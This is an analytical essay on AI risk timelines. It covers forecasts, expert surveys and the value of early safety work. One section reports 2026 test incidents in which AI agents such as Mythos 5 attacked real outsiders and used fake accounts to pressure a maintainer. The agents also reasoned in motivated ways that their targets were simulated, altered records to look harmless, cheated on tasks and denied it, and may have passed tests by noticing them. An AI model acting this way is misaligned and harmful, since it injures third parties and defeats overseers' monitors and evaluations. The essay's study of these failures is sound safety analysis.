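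The human times are also uncertain, and METR had to estimate some of them because nobody had completed the task. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only a little over four months.

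A more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improved at METR's pace, it would trail the extrapolation by about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and if that continues, the delay will grow.

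### AI that does AI research

The other main evidence that dangerous AI is near comes from AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic reports that AI leads about a quarter of its research and development work. According to OpenAI figures cited by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 over the summer of 2026. These figures show that researchers at both companies use AI heavily, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

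A small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 trying to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team examined employee surveys, staffing, computing power, and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

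The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

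Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will produce explosive progress. He points out that when AI took over writing most code, many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete. Companies now release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in research, where AI will do the tasks people can specify, but people will still do the hard-to-specify work in between and so limit the overall speed. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI may make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models.

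Patel thinks mathematics is a better guide than software engineering. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and in 2026 one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that models have shown little talent for asking deep new questions. He argues that this talent matters a great deal in mathematics but less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and can test it by experiment. Much of the work is trying a very large number of ideas from neighbouring fields, which AI already does well.

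The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that Patel assumes the hardest part is already done, which is finding a score that captures intelligence and that a model can't game. Patel replied that such measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters a new game. That is a fair answer for some of the work, but METR's results suggest that it doesn't cover all of it, because every model failed at designing a good test of AI, which is part of AI research.

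### What surveys of experts found

For his 2016 article against Bostrom, Oren Etzioni asked leading AI researchers when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey did not support this conclusion. Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about any threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". The results also agreed with the surveys Bostrom had used, in which more than half of the respondents put the date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell noted that the headline could just as well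 have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about risk need data and that his survey had supplied some. The survey did supply data, but its multiple-choice question couldn't show how likely researchers thought superintelligence was within 25 years. A researcher who saw a 40 percent chance of it in that time would have had to choose "more than 25 years", and so would one who saw no chance.

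*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the same question was asked a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

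Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a particular surgeon or judge who seems hard to replace.

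Whatever the cause, changing the wording of the question shifted the answer by more than most experts differed from one another. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers as a group did not think the danger was centuries away, as Ng had suggested it might be, but weak evidence for any particular decade. The researchers also answered before most of the progress that now worries people.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

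Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

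In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. A Google DeepMind model reached that standard in July 2025.

People who follow AI for a living have made the same mistake. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. In February a new model scored about 12 hours, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. In November, METR's testers reported a working week, which is between her two guesses. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but she may have overcorrected.

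Forecasts of AI's capabilities have also been more accurate than forecasts of its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 technical predictions for the years to 2026 "eerily accurate". But he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, as he has acknowledged. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, which Narayanan and Kapoor say did not happen, while few expected chatbots to flatter some users into delusions.

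This record is evidence against dismissing short forecasts as hype. But it covers a short period of unusually fast progress, when almost any cautious forecast would have looked too slow. Simon made his prediction during an earlier wave of success, and the people who thought him too optimistic were right for decades.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo now works with the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. On 10 November 2026 the group announced a large change in its forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its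 human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent. They then extrapolated several trends. The trend in the quality of AI's research decisions gave July or September 2027, and the trend in how much faster employees say AI makes them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

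Several of these methods rely on data from the same company, and some assume that the METR estimate is about right, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If the true figure were near the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for the change would disappear. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warns that the modelling may contain errors but doubts they would undermine the main conclusions.

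The group has also revised its forecasts in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move in both directions. Still, the same people's forecasts were very different a year earlier, which is a reason to be cautious about planning around 2027.

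Patel also changed his mind that November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

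Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil says they disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development without more computing power or new real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks better AI will find much better ways to use the same computers, and that this will repeat many times before the gains run out. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of this. His median date for full automation is 2040.

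### Why a median date is not enough

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation means only that he thinks it is as likely to come before that date as after it. He also gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will set off runaway progress in AI research within the next three years. Patel's summary puts Erdil's chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a runaway above 50 percent. They disagree a great deal about what will probably happen, but neither thinks anyone can rule out an extreme outcome before 2030.

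Two people can give the same answer to a survey that asks only for the median arrival date of powerful AI, even though only one of them believes the danger is far off. Suppose the first person thinks there is a one-half chance that powerful AI will arrive within 14 years, by 2040, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't already. The chance for each year is then about 5 percent, and the chance for the next three years is 1 − 2^(−3/14), or about 14 percent. The second person also has a median of 2040 but is certain that powerful AI won't arrive before 2036, so that person's chance for the next three years is zero.

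The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey were closer to the first person. The combined answers of those asked about tasks put a 50 percent chance on such machines within 24 years and a 10 percent chance within about four. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that experts expect such machines in 2047 or that they see a 10 percent chance of them by 2027.

Most of these forecasts also concern AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, but AI can be dangerous without doing that. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models became critically dangerous at hacking by the company's own standard, even though AI still couldn't edit Patel's videos. So a forecast for superintelligence is a poor guide to when AI might first cause severe harm.

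Late median forecasts from experts, then, aren't enough to show that the danger is far off, and neither is weak evidence for the 2027 predictions. That evidence is fairly weak, since it depends heavily on one rough estimate at one company, and Naam and Narayanan give good reasons to expect delays. But showing that the danger is far off would also require strong evidence that the delays will be long, and nobody has produced it. One commenter in the 2015 thread about Ng attributed much the same view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The commenter wrote that the institute claimed only that nobody should be confident of having enough time, and did not claim to know that dangerous AI would come soon.

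## Do the failures of today's systems tell us anything about later danger?

Forecasts of AI's abilities don't settle how AI will behave once it has them, so people increasingly look for evidence in what it has already done. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks on their own) attacked real people and companies during tests of their hacking ability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this path ends with AI taking over. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he says in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

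The most closely studied case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 25 July it began a routine evaluation of agents' hacking skills on simulated networks. Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that no real-world harm resulted.

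Anthropic also found four incidents in its own tests. In one, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise and deleted records belonging to the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same summer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full study of its own case, also cites incidents at Meta and Google.

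### From an incident to a catastrophe

Anyone who infers a later catastrophe from these incidents assumes that the behaviour is a real tendency of the models and not something the test produced, that its cause will persist as the models become more able, and that safeguards will improve more slowly than the models do. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Some toddlers really do bite, and they will grow much stronger, but hardly anyone expects them to bite as adults, because the cause goes away.

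No single incident can settle all this. An incident should change a person's mind only as far as it was more likely under one view than under the other. In the language of probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if failures will worsen ÷ chance of it if they will stay manageable)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of one to four) that such failures will worsen as AI improves. If she would have given an incident like AISI's a 90 percent chance of happening if they will worsen and a 60 percent chance if they won't, the incident multiplies her odds by 1.5, and her estimate should rise to about 27 percent. If she would have given it only a 10 percent chance if they won't worsen, it multiplies her odds by 9, and her estimate should rise to about 69 percent.

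So people who were surprised by the incidents have the most to learn from them. A columnist in DT Next had thought it premature at best to write about AI as an existential threat, but took up Soares' argument after that summer. Soares had long expected AI to act against its makers' wishes, so the incidents should not have made him much more confident.

People can also easily count the same evidence several times. The same outside partner built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and each time a misconfiguration left open an internet connection that the model had been told it didn't have, so the incidents are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

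### Did the test produce the behaviour?

AISI's test certainly encouraged this behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and it thinks this pushed the agents towards breaking rules. The testers hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed that a model with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. But the impossible tasks can't explain every case. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some instances an agent took the harmful route immediately, even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

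In August, AISI did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This matters because Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" who were part of the exercise. A model that would attack someone it recognised as a real person has a worse fault than one that mistakes its target for part of an exercise, and better information won't correct that fault.

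Järviniemi and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

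The model often gave poor reasons for thinking its target was simulated, and its clearly invalid reasoning always favored that conclusion. In about one answer in eight, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach whichever conclusion lets it finish the task.

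Anthropic found the same fault in its own incidents. In July it had called three of them closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the history, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In September Anthropic withdrew its July reading and conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. In October it reported unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

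The tests therefore gave the models an opportunity and some encouragement, but they don't seem to have created the tendency. It is much less clear how far the tendency extends beyond hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A search that began with roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

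### Does the cause persist as models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether Mythos 5 was unusual. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it held back, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
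| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate rose with ability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 at Anthropic, and from GPT-5.5 through Sol to Astra at OpenAI. Going by the last row, this may be partly because more able models meet fewer obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attacked, mostly because it couldn't see how to. (Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.) Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 are an exception, with rates close to zero.

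These percentages depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted in seriously harmful ways about 30 percent of the time, far more often than in AISI's scenarios. In AISI's test, Astra usually wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated, so nobody knows how it would have acted on the real internet.

How later models behave depends on what causes the biased reasoning, and the two investigations differ on this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finished tasks favours models that reason their way to convenient conclusions. If so, more such training could make the problem worse. Anthropic looked for a root cause and didn't find one. Biased reasoning did not increase during its training runs, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. Anthropic's evidence on this point is better because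 it had the training records and AISI did not, but Anthropic was also assessing its own product.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) rejects the inference from today's failures to later danger. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would question its instructions when a plan stopped making sense, whereas language models only continue a story that someone else began. On this view, the incidents show the limits of AI's generality, and a machine able to reflect as people do would not have the same fault. That would be a good reply to someone who reasons directly from Mythos 5 to a superintelligence. It gives little reassurance about the models in between, which may become much better at hacking without becoming able to question whether they should do it.

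### A failure of alignment or of security?

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two opposed reactions to these incidents. AI safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment, and they expect incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to reason covertly. Security professionals have largely seen companies neglecting basic precautions, and they see no sign of a new stage in AI.

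The security reading has strong support. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three it has studied in depth. But preventing a model from doing harm doesn't show that it would behave well without those safeguards. Anthropic itself holds that Claude should behave properly when the other protections fail, and in these incidents Claude did not.

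Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem and think known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. However, they deny that decades-old security practice is enough, because controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem that gets harder as the agents improve. They would put additional money into control before alignment. Control limits what an agent can do, whatever its tendencies. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. In their view, society should identify particular dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

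They also list what they got wrong in "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide deployment. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they didn't sufficiently stress how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve in a single field such as hacking. The first is a substantial concession, because much of their case for slow change was that risks arrive with deployment, and deployment is slow.

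Kapoor and Narayanan still differ from Soares mostly in what they assume about safeguards. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, given the right investment and policy. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind. Anthropic's results partly support both views. Its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, so a company can improve its safeguards within weeks when it has a reason to. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

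### Will later failures be as easy to see?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that AI's dangers grow gradually and give society time to respond. The agents' behaviour was discovered and caused a public outcry while they were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". We would not expect such an early warning if the first serious failure left society no chance to recover.

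The failures of 2026 were early, visible and limited, which is evidence against the view that there would be no warning at all. It is much weaker evidence against the view of someone like Soares, who thinks that weak systems fail in small ways and strong ones will fail in large ways. Failures like these are also what we should expect on his view, because the systems of 2026 were still limited, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds should hardly move.

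The incidents were also not very visible. Anthropic found one of its four, which dates from January, only in August, after its first search had missed it. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. In AISI's worst case, the agent altered its earlier record to look harmless once someone questioned it, Lü reports, though Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its own incidents. In other AISI tests that summer, all five of the leading models cheated on hacking tasks and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. People can count only the failures they find, so they would see a record of clumsy failures whether or not there were also skilful ones.

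More capable systems may also fail less visibly during tests. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test only 2 percent of the time. The later Claude models, which hardly ever attacked, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are better behaved or just better at noticing tests. Suppose a safe model would pass such a test 95 percent of the time, and an unsafe one that often recognises tests would pass 80 percent of the time. Someone who started at even odds should then be only 54 percent confident that a model that passed is safe.

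Anthropic's checks before releasing Mythos 5 show that a good test result can mean little. Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but AISI later recorded attempted attacks in 60 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 8 percent for Opus 4.8. According to a post by Redwood Research, Anthropic had argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned version of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. AISI's result doesn't strictly contradict that claim, because Mythos 5's fault was recklessness in pursuit of its task, not a hidden aim. But the tests had given no warning of recklessness this severe, and a hidden aim ought to be harder to find.

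Models' remarks about being tested are also sometimes wrong. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing around it is real, because Mythos 5 stated the same thing while attacking a real person.

### Between speculative and observed

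Some dangers that people once had to argue were possible have now occurred. Agents have attacked strangers without anyone asking them to, and a real company lost records. According to Lü, AISI had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without special prompting. The damage doesn't fit neatly under either present harm or remote risk. It was observable and came from current models, but those models were being tested with their safeguards off.

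Loss of control, though, also requires that nobody can readily stop the system. People stopped the agents of 2026 fairly easily after noticing them, and in Anthropic's four cases the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they were doing. No incident has yet shown an AI system with its own aims holding out against people trying to shut it down, so that part of the fear still rests on argument.

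The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a graded scale rather than a single threshold, and the incidents fall at different levels. Several research findings that point to the same problem, or isolated incidents in real use, belong at Level 2. Measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment are signs of Level 4, and in 2026 there was a little measurable harm and perhaps some evidence of concealment. Level 5 is harm at scale after the means of control have broken down, and nothing that summer came close to it.

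## If the danger is far off, can the work wait?

Andrew Ng compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars partly because he saw nothing useful to do about evil AI yet. The second claim in the argument from distance is that nothing useful can be done yet. How far off the danger is does not determine whether this claim is true. The claim also matters to people who expect powerful AI soon, because they have to decide which projects they have time to finish.

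### How long the work takes

Russell answers Ng directly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 magazine article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He argues that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. He thinks that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, the world would start an emergency project immediately, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

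His argument depends on that last point. If engineers knew that a rocket to deflect the asteroid would take exactly ten years to build, they could spend the first few decades on something else and lose nothing. Without that certainty, they would start early, because they might find out in year nine that the rocket doesn't work.

Russell also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading. Worrying about overpopulation there sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people, whereas companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat after landing.

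In a 2023 profile of Russell for TIME, Henshall retells another comparison from the book. An advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used Russell's aliens to challenge people who think it is too early to do anything. He argues that they ought to have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start each part, and that people without one are just procrastinating.

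These comparisons show that a distant danger can be a reason to start now, but not that there is useful work to do. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and have some idea of how to push one, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI system would look like.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. He says it would have been crazy for them to build a research field around any of these.

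Hanson gives two general reasons to wait. Later researchers will know more, including how people build AI systems and what businesses use them for. They will also have more to spend, because savings grow. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that knowing in detail how a system does its job has usually been the key to controlling it. He also worries that if the public hears many warnings before there is an acute problem, it will ignore them once there is one.

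Researchers who start early can easily study the wrong kind of system. In 2017 Yudkowsky described researchers trying to work out how a machine that learns from rewards could reliably identify what it should value in its model of the world. The leading systems of 2026 grew out of models that predict text, and it isn't obvious how much of the earlier work applies to them.

But people can work on present problems now. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers who wrote about extinction risk for the magazine Noema in 2023, point out that governments pass only a limited number of laws each year and that academics can't study everything. Researchers have already documented harms such as the use of face recognition to track individuals, and have proposed solutions. Someone who tries one of these solutions can also find out fairly soon whether it works, while someone who designs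 a safeguard for a machine that doesn't exist may have to wait decades.

Hanson and Russell disagree mostly about timing and probability. Hanson accepts that building a field makes sense when the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need it. He also accepts that early work would be justified if very powerful AI might appear suddenly and be impossible to influence afterwards, though he thinks many people overestimate the chance of this. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and said he would be very surprised to hear a researcher with broad experience of AI say "We're almost there." Several well-known researchers now expect human-level AI within a few years.

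The concrete systems that Hanson wanted to wait for have also arrived, at least in part. The AI agents that attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026 gave researchers real cases to study and build monitors for. Ng's claim that there is no productive work to do is therefore no longer true of AI agents. It may still be true of superintelligence, if that turns out to be very different from these agents.

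### Which work gains from an early start

Waiting suits some kinds of work much better than others. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. He accepts much of the case for waiting, which he calls "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that they worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that such specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later.

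He describes four kinds of work that gain from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether an effort is going in the wrong direction. The sooner people correct it, the less they waste.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence. Someone who is going to get a degree should usually get it early, so as to have more years in which to use it.
- Growth means increasing the amount of work that people can do later, by investing money or by persuading others to join. Ord thinks an hour spent on building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
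- Work with serial depth has many stages that people must complete in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Hiring ten times as many builders in the last month won't help much.

Ord is least sure about the fourth. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, so he couldn't say how many years ahead deep research would have to start. Overall, he recommends building money, skills and influence first and leaving most of the specific research until later. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether the risk is credible or persuades other academics to take it seriously.

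One reader of the essay commented that concrete research teaches people things they would never learn from planning. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for better information, because someone has to produce that information, often by trying things that don't work.

Ord was writing about a danger he expected to arrive mostly 25 to 35 years later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for some direct work now. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on the problem will have had a chance to make it safe, whereas several generations of researchers will have had that chance if it arrives in 2060.

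He compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. His simpler model multiplies three ratios:

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (usefulness of today's work if soon ÷ usefulness if later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

The third ratio accounts for additional work on a problem tending to achieve less when people have already done a lot. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the three ratios. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, an additional hour of work on the "soon" case was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later case, even though AI was far more likely to come later.

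A second model, which assumes that work done today attracts more work in future, favours the later case by about one and a half to one. The guesses came from just five people and varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the third ratio alone. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and that people may be neglecting the early case. He suspects one reason is embarrassment. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will look as if they wasted their time.

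### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much a late start matters. Suppose the danger has the same chance, p, of arriving in each year, and preparing for it takes L years. If people start now, the chance that the danger arrives before they finish is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If they start d years late, they will also be unprepared whenever the danger arrives between year L and year L + d. The delay therefore adds this much to their chance of being unprepared:

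(1 − p)^L − (1 − p)^(L + d)

If the danger has a 3 percent chance of arriving each year and preparation takes ten years, there is a 26 percent chance that it arrives before preparation is finished, even if work starts immediately. Waiting five years adds another 10 percentage points. The table shows the results of a five-year delay in this case and four others.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Length of project | Chance that starting now is too late | Added by a five-year delay |
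|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 years | 5% | 2 points |
| 3% | 10 years | 26% | 10 points |
| 3% | 2 years | 6% | 13 points |
| 15% | 10 years | 80% | 11 points |
| 15% | 2 years | 28% | 40 points |

The five-year delay makes a ten-year project more likely to finish after the danger arrives. The increase is about the same whether the yearly chance of the danger arriving is 3 percent or 15 percent. At 3 percent, the danger probably won't arrive during the five added years, while at 15 percent it will probably arrive before the project could finish even without the delay. The increase is largest, at about 15 percentage points, when the yearly chance is about 8 percent.

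People who expect the danger soon should choose short projects and start them immediately. If the danger has a 15 percent chance of arriving each year, a two-year project has a good chance of finishing in time, but a five-year delay would remove most of that chance. Someone who believes the forecasts for 2027 has little reason to begin a ten-year research programme, except in case those forecasts are wrong.

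Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which Hanson thinks overstates the near-term danger. He argues that if researchers have taken 70 years to get halfway to human-level AI, they are less likely to cover the other half in the next five years than a constant chance would suggest. Other forecasters would make the opposite correction and put most of the probability in the next few years.

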